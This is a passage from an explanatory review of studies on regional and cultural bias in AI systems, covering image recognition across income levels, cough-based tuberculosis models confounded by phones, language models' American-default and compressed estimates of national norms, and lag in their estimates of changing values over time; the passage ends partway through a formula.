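On GeoDE, by contrast, Richards and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's ImageNet accuracy and its regional gap. The ResNets, an older family of models, had an average gap of 5.0 points, and the best CLIP model had a gap of 6.5 points. On Dollar Street, the corresponding gaps were 14.5 and 17.0 points.

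Poverty probably explains some of the difference between the two collections. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) reports that about 55% of the African pictures in Dollar Street come from low-income homes and none of the European ones do, so comparing Africa with Europe in this collection also means comparing poor homes with richer ones. GeoDE's contributors all had smartphones, since they took their pictures with a mobile app, and they followed strict instructions about framing. The Dollar Street gap is a poor estimate of how much accuracy a model would lose between, say, a middle-class home in Lagos and one in Madrid.

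Neither larger models nor larger training sets reliably narrowed the regional gap, although these comparisons had wide uncertainty. Retraining on more representative pictures did narrow it. Richards and colleagues took a model trained on ImageNet and used pictures from Dollar Street to retrain only its last layer, which turns the network's internal description of a picture into a name. Accuracy on other Dollar Street pictures rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the regional gap fell from 17.1 to 5.5 percentage points.

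A rise of 53 points is too large to be mainly due to geography. The original model had to use ImageNet's categories, which match Dollar Street's only loosely, and retraining taught it Dollar Street's names. But retraining also raised accuracy on GeoDE, whose pictures come from other people and other homes, from 65.4% to 77.0%, and shrank the gap there from 4.9 to 1.6 points. Retraining changed only the last layer, so the rest of the network must already have been extracting useful information from these pictures. Much of the error came from how the last layer connected this information to names.

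### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The gap has not closed in the image models measured since then, though it has narrowed in at least one family. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a large model trained on unlabeled pictures was still 23% less accurate on Dollar Street for the lowest income group than for the highest. The relative difference between Europe and Africa was just over 14%, compared with just over 17% for the model's predecessor. The predecessor's own paper, *DINOv2* (2023), reports a 25.7% drop between the two regions, but the two papers evidently measured it differently, so only the comparison within the newer paper supports the claim of progress.

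*SigLIP 2* (2025) describes a newer model of CLIP's type, trained on several languages partly to make it work better across cultures. For one size of model, accuracy on Dollar Street rose from 52.1% to 55.2%. After ten examples per region, the new model assigned 44.4% of GeoDE pictures to the right region, up from 36.2%. Even so, the differences in recognition accuracy between income groups and between regions hardly narrowed, if at all. Researchers can also give the model a picture's origin directly by naming the country in the prompt.

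*STAMP* (2026) proposes a way to predict how well an image model will do on new kinds of data. In a test on 1,600 Dollar Street pictures, models that ranked higher on ImageNet mostly ranked higher on these pictures too. The models the method favoured did better for every income group, but they gained more accuracy on pictures from richer homes. Monthly incomes in this sample ran from $210 to $1,841, which leaves out the very poor households where DeVries and colleagues found the lowest accuracy.

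Models such as CLIP and SigLIP often provide the visual part of a vision-language model, a chatbot that can answer questions about pictures. The available comparisons of these chatbots use different tasks, and the results depend heavily on the task:

- *CultureVLM* (2025) asks questions about pictures of cultural subjects. GPT-4o answered 90.9% correctly for Europe and 88.7% for Africa. A large open model, Qwen2-VL 72B, did slightly better for Africa than for Europe.
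- *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) asks models to name the city in a photograph. Four models averaged 56.5% for Western countries and 37.4% for African ones. The gap was 26.8 points for GPT-4o but only 9.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.
- *ValueGround* (2026) uses pairs of pictures to test whether models can connect what a picture shows with the values of a particular country. Six newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, averaged 68.8% for the United States and 58.1% for Mexico, the hardest country.

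The difference between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same photographs suggests that the size of a gap depends partly on how developers train a model, not only on how difficult the pictures are. None of these tasks replaces a test on household objects, because a model that knows a country's monuments well may still fail to recognise its soap. The newest of the three tests mostly covers smaller and faster models. The largest current systems may have a much smaller gap for ordinary objects, but these results cannot confirm it.

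### Coughs, phones and tuberculosis

In medicine, equipment can also create a local pattern. Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize*, tested models that estimate from the sound of a cough whether someone has tuberculosis. Early studies had reported AUCs of around 0.95, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, but researchers had almost always tested models on held-back records from the same small collections used to train them. Zhang and colleagues trained models on each of three public collections and tested them on the other two. One collection came from Zambia, one from Nairobi, and one, called CODA, from several countries in Africa and Asia.

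The best model, a neural network trained on the Zambian coughs, had an AUC of 0.76 on other Zambian patients and 0.58 on CODA. Networks trained on Nairobi or CODA had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.64 within the same dataset and below 0.6 on the others. Simpler models built on hand-designed sound features also failed to transfer reliably.

The kind of cough sometimes differed along with the country. The Zambian network scored 0.74 on requested coughs from Nairobi and 0.63 on natural ones. The Zambian participants had also coughed on request, so a good part of the drop on the natural coughs probably reflects the kind of cough. This cannot explain the failure on CODA, where the coughs were requested too.

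Zhang and colleagues found that the recordings' acoustic features clustered by collection and recording device much more clearly than by whether the person had tuberculosis. In CODA, both the phone used and the rate of tuberculosis varied by country. The sound of a phone therefore predicts tuberculosis in these data, just as a red box predicts a sale before Lunar New Year, but the same phone may not help predict tuberculosis in other countries.

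To see whether models used this pattern, the researchers closely reproduced the winning entry from a competition on the CODA data. Where a country's share of tuberculosis cases was 10 points higher, the model's average estimate was 13 points higher for people with the disease and 12 points higher for people without it. The exact figures are uncertain because they rely on one average per country from at most seven countries, but such similar increases are hard to explain if the model had mainly learned the sound of the disease.

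A more cautious version reduced both increases to about 3 points. Among other changes, Zhang and colleagues removed high frequencies and balanced the training data by country as well as by diagnosis. They made these changes together, so it is unclear which helped most. A doctor would reasonably consider the country's disease rate, but a model that infers it from a phone will be wrong when people in another country use the same phone.

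In the Zambian collection, researchers had often recorded the same people on three phones and a professional recorder at once. The patients, coughs and diagnoses were therefore almost identical across devices, so the effect of the device could be tested by itself. Models still generally did worse on a device other than the one used in training. Networks trained on a single phone had AUCs of 0.655, 0.675 and 0.725 on the professional recorder. A network trained on all three phones reached 0.732, which was clearly better than the single-phone average but barely better than the best single phone.

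Zhang and colleagues also trained a simple model without sound, using facts such as age, HIV status, fever and weight loss. Trained in Zambia, it had an AUC of 0.75 there, 0.65 in Nairobi and 0.66 on CODA. They conclude that differences in recording matter more than differences between populations. The comparison partly supports this, since the model without sound transferred more consistently. But it still lost over a third of its advantage over guessing, which recording equipment cannot have caused. Weight loss had a similar weight in all three collections, but the weights on some other symptoms changed, so the relationship between symptoms and disease was also partly local.

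The competition's models had AUCs of 0.69 to 0.74 on CODA but 0.48 to 0.62 in a separate test on Peruvian patients, although the recording procedure was very similar. The drop could have more than one cause. The Peruvian researchers mainly blamed differences between the populations, whereas Zhang and colleagues believe recording conditions also played a substantial part.

Zhang and colleagues tried several training methods designed to ignore differences between collections, but none helped consistently. They suspect that the sound of tuberculosis is weak compared with that of the equipment, and that the collections are too small and unbalanced for a method to separate the two. Adding more countries would help only if the data collection were carefully designed. If each new country uses a different phone and has a different rate of tuberculosis, the model can learn to associate that phone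 with the disease.

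## Do language models treat one society's customs as everyone's?

Language models are already used around the world, whereas an image model or a cough model fails abroad only after someone deploys it there. The same chatbot answers people in Jakarta, Lagos and Madrid, many of whom ask about manners, family or work without naming a country. The model's default answer may then follow one society's customs, and it may keep giving wrong advice even after the user names a different society.

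### Ninety societies and 150 scenarios

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four leading models' estimates with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. Participants rated 150 combinations of 15 everyday behaviours and 10 situations, such as kissing in a public park or bargaining in a restaurant, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked each model to estimate the average rating that people in a given society would give each combination.

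One of the scenarios is arguing at a party. Suppose people in three countries give it average ratings of −1.5, −1.0 and −0.5, and a model estimates −1.2, −1.0 and −0.8. The model puts the countries in the right order, but the differences between its estimates are only 40% as large as the real ones. Eriksson and colleagues measure this with a ratio they call compression, which is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the model's estimates across societies divided by the standard deviation of the surveyed averages. Here the ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A ratio of 1 would mean the estimates vary as much as the surveyed averages do.

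The ratio does not show whether the model ranked the countries correctly. If the model had estimated −0.8, −1.0 and −1.2, the ratio would still be 0.4, although the model would have rated the strictest country as the most lenient. The researchers therefore also calculated, for each scenario, the correlation between the model's estimates and the survey results across the 90 societies. A further correlation, across the 150 scenarios within one society, measures whether a model can tell acceptable from unacceptable behaviour there.

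| Model | Compression | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

In all four models' ratings, the differences between societies were less than half as large as in the survey. Correcting for sampling error in the survey raises the ratios only to between 0.47 and 0.54. Within a society, the models spread their ratings more widely than people did, so a general tendency to avoid extreme numbers doesn't explain the smaller differences. The high correlations in the last column mostly reflect what societies have in common, so a model that gave American ratings for every country would probably do well on that measure too.

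A low compression ratio can be reasonable, because someone who knows little about a country does best to guess near the world average. If a set of estimates has a correlation of r with the truth, the straight-line prediction with the smallest squared error has r times the spread of the truth. GPT-5's correlation was 0.27, so its ratio should have been about 0.27, but it was 0.49. Dividing 0.27 by 0.49 gives 0.55, so when GPT-5 rates a society one point above its average for a scenario, the society's survey rating is only about half a point above the survey average. This estimate is rough because both the correlation and the ratio are averages over 150 scenarios. The weak correlation is a more serious problem than the low ratio, because it means that the models often cannot tell which societies are stricter.

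The models did much better on some behaviours than on others. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Accuracy was highest for behaviours the survey's participants tended to call vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in such behaviours, so the training text contains more about them. This explanation fits the fact that writers tend to leave out what their readers take for granted, but 15 behaviours are too few to confirm it.

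### Ratings for nowhere in particular

The researchers also asked the models to rate the scenarios with no society named, and compared these default answers with each model's answers for the 90 societies. In three of the four models, the default answers were closest to the answers for the United States. In Claude Opus 4.6, Australia came narrowly first and the United States second. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also near the top. Typicality does not explain the match with the United States, which came between 40th and 81st when the researchers ranked the 90 societies by how typical they were in the models' estimates.

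But the default answers were not especially close to the ratings Americans gave in the survey. By that measure, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th. The models default to their own estimate of American norms, which differs from actual American norms.

These distances are small on a scale that spans five points. GPT-5's default answers differed from its American ones by 0.11 points on average, and from its average for all societies by 0.19. The models' estimates for different countries are so similar that the choice of default has little effect on the ratings. The larger errors occur when a user names a country and the rating barely changes.

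English prompts might have hidden some of what the models had learned about other countries, so Eriksson and colleagues repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies in the languages of the original survey. This restored between 22% and 69% of the missing variation, depending on the model, and raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12.

More variation between a model's estimates for different countries is an improvement only if it matches real differences. To test this, the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 about each country in its own language, the spread of its estimates rose from 41% to 80% of the surveyed spread. But for each point of difference in the survey, its estimates differed by 0.41 points, barely more than the 0.40 in English, so nearly all the added variation was unrelated to real differences.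 Two other models improved slightly, but within the margin of error. No model reproduced the surveyed differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, which used the same Arabic questionnaire, in either English or Arabic.

### Advice for five countries and for seventy

People ask chatbots for advice more often than for ratings. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tested such advice with 9,261 records about customs in 75 countries. They took the customs from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian website, and used a language model to turn each one into a situation and a question that do not mention the country. In one record, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the question is what the host should do with it. According to the Atlas, people in Indonesia do not open gifts when they receive them, so the right answer for Indonesia is to put the present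 aside.

Three open models of moderate size answered the questions: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B. In one version, they chose between two options, such as opening the present now or later. In the other, they wrote advice in their own words, and two other language models judged whether it matched the custom. Human annotators agreed with each judge about 86% of the time, and when they disagreed, the judge was usually stricter.

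When given only the situation and the question, the models gave advice that matched local custom far more often for Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States than for the other 70 countries. The gap was 21.8 percentage points for Llama, 26.3 for Gemma and 23.6 for Qwen. In multiple choice it was 7.9, −1.4 and 11.2 points (Gemma did slightly worse on the five Anglophone countries), so a test that uses only multiple choice would miss most of the gap. Multiple choice is easier because one of the options already describes the custom. Even when no country was named, the models picked the right option 70% to 78% of the time, which suggests that the wording often gave it away.

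Arif and colleagues then added information to the prompt. Some records came with a value, meaning the general principle behind a custom, such as the importance of not offending others. The gap in free answers narrowed as follows:

| Information added to the question | Lead of the five Anglophone countries |
|---|---|
| None | 21.8 to 26.3 points |
| Value | 20.0 to 21.8 points |
| Country | 6.9 to 8.7 points |
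| Country and value | 5.8 to 7.3 points |
| Country and the custom itself | 0.8 to 3.4 points |

The rows with a value cover only the 3,495 records that had one, so they are not strictly comparable with the other rows. In the last row, more than 92% of all answers were right, which leaves little room for a gap.

Naming the country raised the share of matching answers by 16 to 24 points for the other 70 countries and by 3 to 7 points for the Anglophone five. Adding a value without naming a country did little to narrow the gap between the two groups, but adding one alongside a country helped a model choose among the things it associated with that country. Gemma's suggestions for a free weekend in Hungary included thermal baths and long walks but left out family, although the Atlas describes free time there as revolving around family. With the value added, Gemma listed visiting relatives first.

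The choice of customs may explain part of the original gap. An Australian guide probably gives more space to foreign practices that would surprise an Australian, and those are the most likely to clash with an Anglophone default. But the wrong answers also followed a pattern. Arif and colleagues read 45 answers that had missed a custom from outside the Anglophone countries, and all but one recommended a specific behaviour that conflicted with the custom, usually from direct, punctual and informal office etiquette. Examples included calling a colleague by first name, filling a silence in a meeting and treating a fifteen-minute delay as unprofessional.

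The models' internal numbers also provide evidence of an American default that doesn't depend on which answers count as correct. A language model converts a prompt into lists of numbers and revises them through a series of layers. The researchers recorded one of these lists just before the answer began, with and without the country's name in the prompt. In all three models, naming the United States changed the numbers less than naming any of the other 74 countries did. The change was about half as large as the average for non-Anglophone countries in Llama and Gemma, and about three quarters as large in Qwen. Results for the other Anglophone countries were less consistent. New Zealand, for example, had only the 31st-smallest change in Gemma. Countries whose names changed the numbers more also tended to gain more correct answers from being named, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65.

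### When the prompt contradicts the country

A user or a retrieved web page may also give the chatbot false information. Arif and colleagues simulated this by naming Indonesia and falsely adding that people there open gifts immediately. Given only the country, Llama matched the documented customs in 58% of its free answers, Gemma in 63% and Qwen in 75%. Adding a false custom lowered these figures to 18%, 16% and 43%. Even on questions they had answered correctly from the country's name alone, the models kept the right answer only 26%, 24% and 52% of the time.

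To find out what had happened to the right answer, the researchers blocked attention to the false sentence in four of Llama's 32 layers and six of Gemma's 48, all near the middle or a little before it. Attention is how a language model passes information from earlier words to later ones. On questions the models could answer from the country alone, right answers rose from 26% to 66% in Llama and from 18% to 73% in Gemma. Blocking attention to it in every layer raised them to 89% and 86%, but that is almost the same as leaving the sentence out. Blocking it in a later group of layers did not help. Qwen's design rules out this method, so the researchers erased the sentence's numbers at an early layer instead, and right answers rose from 53% to 93%.

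The same interventions recovered far fewer answers on questions that the models had got wrong when the country was named. So the false sentence had overridden information about the country that the models still had.

The contradiction affected some models more than others. Arif and colleagues measured how similar the 75 countries were to one another in each model's internal numbers, before and after adding a custom. In Llama, these similarities barely changed whether the custom was true or false (correlations of 0.95 and 0.96). In Qwen, the correlation was 0.94 with a true custom and 0.86 with a false one. The researchers also derived a measure of conflict from the difference between the models' responses to true and false customs. It predicted whether Qwen would keep to the right answer with an AUC of 0.73, but for Llama and Gemma the AUC was only 0.58, little better than guessing.

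How the prompt presented a custom affected the models' answers more than whether the custom was true. When the prompt attributed the false custom to a guide to local customs, the models answered correctly only 5% to 8% of the time. When the user added a doubt about it, Llama answered correctly 43% of the time, Gemma 60% and Qwen 91%.

Following the prompt is not always a fault, since a family may open presents at once whatever the local custom. Qwen often treated the sentence as a condition of the story and sometimes mentioned that the usual custom was different. Llama more often presented the false custom as a fact about the country. For example, when the prompt named only the country, Llama correctly described declining a second helping in Sweden as polite. When the prompt contained the opposite claim, it described declining as impolite there. The models also kept to the right answer 8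 to 17 points more often for the five Anglophone countries, so people elsewhere are more exposed to such errors.

### Is the default always American?

Results from other tests are less uniform. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models a survey of 24 questions about work and life, which is scored on six dimensions, including individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. They added up the differences between each model's scores and those of China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States.

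When no country was named, five of the eight models were closest to the United States. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran, and Mistral Large was far from all six countries. The two models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were further from China than any of the other models, so a developer's location does not determine the default. The distances need some caution because they depend partly on a constant included in each score to centre the scale on 50. The comparison also covered only six countries, so a model whose answers were really closest to Britain or Sweden would still be matched to one of those six.

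Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, asked one model, Gemini 3 Flash, to complete sentences such as "Time is like ...". They collected 20 metaphors for each of five concepts under six conditions: Brazil, China, India, Japan, the United States and no country. Another model converted each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings had similar numbers. The researchers checked whether the metaphors from the no-country condition were closer to the American ones or to those for another country.

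For time, the default was closer to the United States than to India or Brazil. For death, it was closer to the United States than to China, India or Brazil. But for success, it was closer to Japan than to the United States. For freedom, it was closer to the United States than to India, but closer to Brazil than to the United States. For family, no comparison showed a significant difference.

The two results that lean away from the United States are weak evidence. They pass only the loosest threshold for significance, and one or two of the 20 comparisons would probably pass it by chance. The results that lean towards the United States may have a simpler explanation than a Western way of thinking. Metaphors for India and China often contained local images. Of the 20 metaphors for death in India, 17 described a clay pot breaking, and most of those for China described a leaf returning to its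 roots. Default metaphors rarely had such images, so they may be close to the American ones mainly because those contain fewer local images too.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and give too much weight to a country's customs. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, tested this with situations in which a custom conflicts with a personal wish. At a meal in India, for example, a guest can wait for the host to start eating, or eat while the food is hot. Neither choice is simply correct, so the researchers measured how often each model let the wish override the custom.

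Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.4 mini most often allowed people to ignore the custom. Mistral 7B almost always chose the custom, even when both people in the situation would have preferred to ignore it. Post-training made Llama more permissive and Mistral stricter, so this behaviour does not come only from raw text.

The models were also more permissive when the situation took place in a Western or Latin American country and stricter for much of Asia and the Middle East, so they took the country into account. They treated customs as more negotiable in some regions than in others, regardless of what an individual there might want. Eriksson and colleagues found differences between countries that were too small, but simply making countries more distinct could make this problem worse.

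### Does naming the country solve the problem?

A reasonable objection to worrying about defaults is that a model can't avoid them. If somebody asks what to do with a present and doesn't mention Indonesia, the model has to use some default, and any default will be wrong for many people. If naming the country largely corrects the answer, the model has learned that customs differ and was wrong only about who was asking.

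Several findings support this objection. In Arif and colleagues' experiment, naming the country removed about two thirds of the gap between the five Anglophone countries and the rest. Their models' internal numbers also contained some real information about how countries resemble one another. Countries close together in these numbers tended to be close in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.52, or 0.23 to 0.44 after allowing for geography. The American default in the ratings and metaphors is also consistent with the objection, because it only shows which guess the models make.

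But the ratings for named societies do count against it. Eriksson and colleagues named the society in every main prompt, and the models' ratings still differed between societies by less than half as much as they should have. The models also often placed the wrong societies among the strictest. Asking directly how appropriate a behaviour was, or using a scale from 0 to 100, did not raise the compression ratio above 0.55 for any model. All four models have successors that the study did not test, so newer systems may do better.

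Luther and Brown measured the effect of naming a culture more directly, by telling the model which country to answer for. This reduced the total distance to the six countries for seven of the eight models. DeepSeek V3.1's total fell by about 24%, from 1,037 points to 792, while Llama 3.1 got worse for five of the six countries. Most surprisingly, naming France increased the models' combined distance from France by 14%, and all eight ended up closer to the United States than to France.

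Answers can still fall short when the gap between groups of countries closes. In Arif and colleagues' experiment, 25% to 42% of the free answers did not fully match the custom even with the country named. Many of these were incomplete rather than wrong. In a sample of 60 partly matching answers, 36 gave accurate advice about the country but left out the custom in question, as with the weekend in Hungary. The models often had the missing information. When they picked the right option in multiple choice, their free answers to the same questions matched the custom only 65% of the time for Llama, 69% for Gemma and 81% for Qwen. The models that worked out a user's nationality from a conversation but gave an oven temperature in the wrong units failed in a similar way.

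The objection also assumes that a model treats its default as a guess. Arif and colleagues tested this, in effect, by stating a true custom without naming its country. When the custom differed from the default, the models followed it in only 61% to 67% of cases for the 70 non-Anglophone countries, compared with 88% to 92% when the prompt also named the country. In one case, the prompt stated that most people point at things with their chin, which is the custom in Samoa. Gemma called this a trick question and replied, "People typically point with their finger." Gemma followed the custom once the prompt named Samoa.

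The sentence about chins is false as a claim about people everywhere, so there was some reason to reject it. But Gemma's correction was just as general, and it did not mention that the user might be describing one place. This is the clearest case in these studies of a model treating a local custom as universal.

The studies do not measure how often this happens when the prompt contains no claim to reject. Arif and colleagues' judges compared each answer with the custom of a country that the prompt had not named. The answer "it depends where you are" would have lost marks, although it may be the best reply. The gap of 22 to 26 points is therefore good evidence about whose customs the models default to, but weaker evidence that they present those customs as everyone's.

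### Training on some countries and testing on others

If the remaining errors come from missing facts, training on data from more countries should improve answers about those countries and do little for the rest. If the model already has the facts but fails to use them, the training should also improve answers about countries it didn't cover.

Arif and colleagues tested this by training their models on customs from 67 countries and leaving out eight others. When the prompt didn't include a custom, the share of correct free-form answers for the 67 countries rose by 11.8 points for Llama, 10.0 for Gemma and 4.5 for Qwen. For the other eight, it rose by 6.8, 8.0 and 3.6 points, which is 58% to 80% as much. Some of what the models learned must have been general, such as committing to one custom instead of listing several options. The rest was probably specific to the countries in the training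 data. Even after training, fewer than 79% of answers were correct when the prompt named only the country.

The same training made the models more likely to follow a false custom. When the researchers added examples that corrected false customs, the models gave the right answer about as often for the countries in the training data (85% to 92% of the time) as for the others (86% to 93%). But they also became 5 to 7 points less likely to follow a true custom than before any of this training.

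*CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers a harder task, using 1,661 simulated conversations between people from different countries. In one, a person from Cyprus and a person from Singapore argue about what makes a good neighbour. The model has to decide when a mediator should step in and what to say. Lee and colleagues attribute weak mediation mainly to models failing to use information they already have, which agrees with the results on customs.

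Before special training, the models chose the right moment in 11% to 36% of conversations, compared with about 17% for guessing. Training on 1,503 of the conversations raised this to more than 91% for three open models. That figure alone does not show how well the skill would transfer to a country missing from the training data, because the training and test conversations came from the same pool of scenarios. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, also wrote all the conversations and introduced each quarrel as instructed, so the trained models may partly have learned how GPT-4o mini writes the start of a quarrel, which would also be a local pattern.

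### National averages as ground truth

All these scores depend on a standard for what is normal in a country. The participants in the 90-society survey were not a representative sample. On average, 70% of them were students, and the mean age was 28. The average for one scenario in one society was typically calculated from 54 ratings.

Eriksson and colleagues checked in several ways whether this could explain the models' poor results. For three questions that representative surveys had also asked, such as belief in God, their country averages correlated with the representative ones at 0.73 to 0.85. They also asked GPT-5 to estimate the ratings of university students specifically, and compared its estimates with the students' own ratings in 54 societies. The correlation across societies rose only from 0.28 to 0.30. Sampling error also explains little of the problem, since perfect estimates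 would still have correlated at about 0.90 with the survey.

The survey also found that the models' errors were larger in less developed societies, much as with the American model of school results, but this may not be mainly a bias against poorer countries. Those societies also tended to have more unusual norms, and their average ratings varied less between scenarios. After the researchers accounted for both, most of the relation between error and development disappeared, and for some models all of it did. Because the range of ratings is closely related to development, the data cannot fully separate their effects.

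Even an accurate average can describe few people. If half a country rates a behaviour +2.5 and the other half rates it −2.5, the average is 0, even though nobody gave that rating. Records based on the Cultural Atlas have a similar limitation because each gives one custom for a whole country. A young person in a large city may do something else, and advice that suits that person would count as a mistake.

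Borah and colleagues asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do in a situation and what would be socially appropriate. Participants agreed with one another least when the situation took place in their own country. People may see more exceptions to customs they know well and rely on a simpler picture of customs abroad. The language models they tested did not reliably reproduce these disagreements. Even for the best model, the correlation between how much its answers varied and how much people's answers varied was only 0.24.

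## Do language models treat one period's attitudes as permanent?

Surveys of norms and values describe a country in a particular year, and its attitudes may change afterwards. A model can therefore learn something true about a country and apply it to the wrong decade. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, and Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoCulture*, tested for this in much the same way, using surveys that repeat the same questions in the same countries every few years. The researchers gave a language model a question, its answer options and a country, and asked what share of people would choose each option. They asked once without naming a year and again for particular survey years, then compared the model's percentages with the survey results.

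Canadian attitudes to abortion changed markedly between 1999 and 2022. When Saha and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 about each of these years, its two answers were nearly the same.

### Forty countries on a map

Daryani and colleagues used ten questions from the World Values Survey, on subjects such as God, abortion, trust and the qualities children should learn. They chose 40 countries that had each been surveyed three or four times between about 1999 and 2023, which gave 134 national surveys. They turned each set of answers into a position on a two-axis map that political scientists have long used to compare cultures. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and political participation.

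Countries lie an average of 0.40 units from the centre of this map. When the prompt named a country but no year, the models' answers were fairly close to the country's latest survey. The average distance was 0.15 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.19 for GPT-5.5 and 0.24 for Qwen3.6-Plus. When the prompt named no country, the distances ranged from 0.49 to 0.62.

To find out which period an undated answer described, the researchers looked for the survey of that country closest to it on the map. They call this survey the model's implicit anchor. In the 36 countries whose values had moved noticeably, the anchor was older than the latest survey by an average of 4.5 years for Gemini, 4.7 for Qwen, 6.0 for GPT and 7.0 for Claude. Gemini's and Qwen's answers were closest to the latest survey in more than half of the countries, so their average lags come from a minority of countries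 with long lags.

These lags are weaker evidence of an outdated picture than they seem. A lag cannot be negative, so an answer ahead of the latest survey would count as zero, while an error in the other direction would count as a lag. Picking one of each country's surveys at random would give an average lag of about 1.2 surveys, compared with 0.7 to 1.0 for the models. A simple delay also doesn't explain the direction of the errors. Most countries moved towards secular and self-expression values, so outdated answers should be too close to the traditional and survival ends. Claude, Gemini and GPT did place countries slightly too close to the traditional end, but Claude, GPT and Qwen also placed them too far towards self-expression.

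An earlier study, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025), found no lag. It compared answers from several models, including GPT-5, with the last three rounds of the same survey, and the answers were closest to the latest round. This is compatible with the result from Daryani and colleagues, because their lag appears only when each country is matched to its own closest survey. When they averaged over countries, the latest survey fitted best for all four of their models, though only narrowly for Claude, whose average distance was 0.180 to the latest survey and 0.184 to the one before it.

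The lag is also measured from each country's latest survey, which in most of the 40 countries took place between 2017 and 2020. The most recent survey, in India, dates from 2023, and the data in *ChronoCulture* end in 2022, so neither study can show how far the models lag behind current attitudes.

Naming the year of the latest survey changed the average distance between the answers and that survey by less than 0.01 in every model. If the lag were only a default, naming the year should have removed it, much as naming Indonesia corrected much of the advice about opening presents. A large change was unlikely, because an undated question and a question about 2018 refer to roughly the same period, but the models' answers were far enough from the survey that they could have moved much closer to it.

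### Knowing when a country changed

The models' answers changed when the prompt named different years. Between a country's first and last survey, the answers moved in broadly the right direction (within 90 degrees of the real change) for 83% to 92% of countries, but they usually didn't move far enough. In ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, including Germany, Brazil and Thailand, the median movement was 0.45 times the real one for Claude, 0.56 for Gemini, 0.58 for GPT and 0.68 for Qwen. In four countries that had hardly changed, such as Russia and Colombia, all the models' answers moved more than the survey results. A model that gave every country the same moderate drift would make both mistakes.

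A model that assumed all societies modernise would also get most directions of change right, because nearly all the countries became more secular and more inclined to self-expression. Daryani and colleagues used a shuffling test to separate this assumption from knowledge of a country's history.

Suppose a country becomes more secular between 2005 and 2012, then more inclined to self-expression between 2012 and 2018. On the map, it moves along one axis and then along the other. The test compares each of a model's steps with the real step over the same years, using the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if both steps point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A model that has the history right scores 1 on both steps. If the researchers swap its two steps, so that each is compared with the wrong period, the score falls to 0. Another model moves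 the country diagonally in both periods, equally towards secular and self-expression values. Each step is 45 degrees off, so the model scores 0.71 both before and after the swap. The score doesn't change because the model captures the overall trend but not when each change happened.

| Model | Average score in the real order | Average score after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.40 | 0.28 |
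| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Most of each model's score remained after the shuffling, so that part came from the general trend. The drop was clear for Gemini, barely significant for Claude and not significant for the other two. The test has little power in countries with only three surveys, because they have just two steps to swap. In the 14 countries with four surveys, the drops were larger and GPT's was also significant. When the researchers instead left out nine countries with incomplete questionnaires, only Gemini's drop remained significant. Qwen came closest to the right amount of movement in the ten steadily moving countries, but no version of the test showed that it captured the timing of changes, so predicting a larger change doesn't prove that a model has more information about when it happened.

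A country whose attitudes reverse direction is a harder case, because the general trend gives the wrong answer. Daryani and colleagues found six clear reversals, in India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe, and tested four models on each, making 24 cases. They counted a reversal as reproduced if the model's path turned by at least 120 degrees at the right survey and covered at least half the real distance around the turn. Four cases passed: Claude and GPT for Japan, GPT for Indonesia and Gemini for Jordan.

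Three other cases had a sharp enough turn but too little movement. Claude's path for Zimbabwe turned by 150 degrees, close to the real 146, but covered only 19% of the distance. Even the seven sharp turns are weak evidence that the models had learned the reversals. If steps pointed in random directions, a third of the turns, or eight out of 24, would exceed 120 degrees.

### The same question in two different years

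A position on the map combines several questions, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Saha and colleagues avoided this by comparing one question at a time. Each of the 10,360 pairs in *ChronoCulture* contains the same question, asked in the same country in an older and a newer year. The 408 questions come from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, a similar project, and cover 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. Saha and colleagues tested six models, ranging from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 to GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

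To measure how far opinion moved, the researchers used a normalised Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the answers into account. Let F(j) be the share of people who chose option j or any option before it. For a question with K equally spaced options, the distance is the average gap between the two years' running totals, leaving out the last option, where both totals are 100%:

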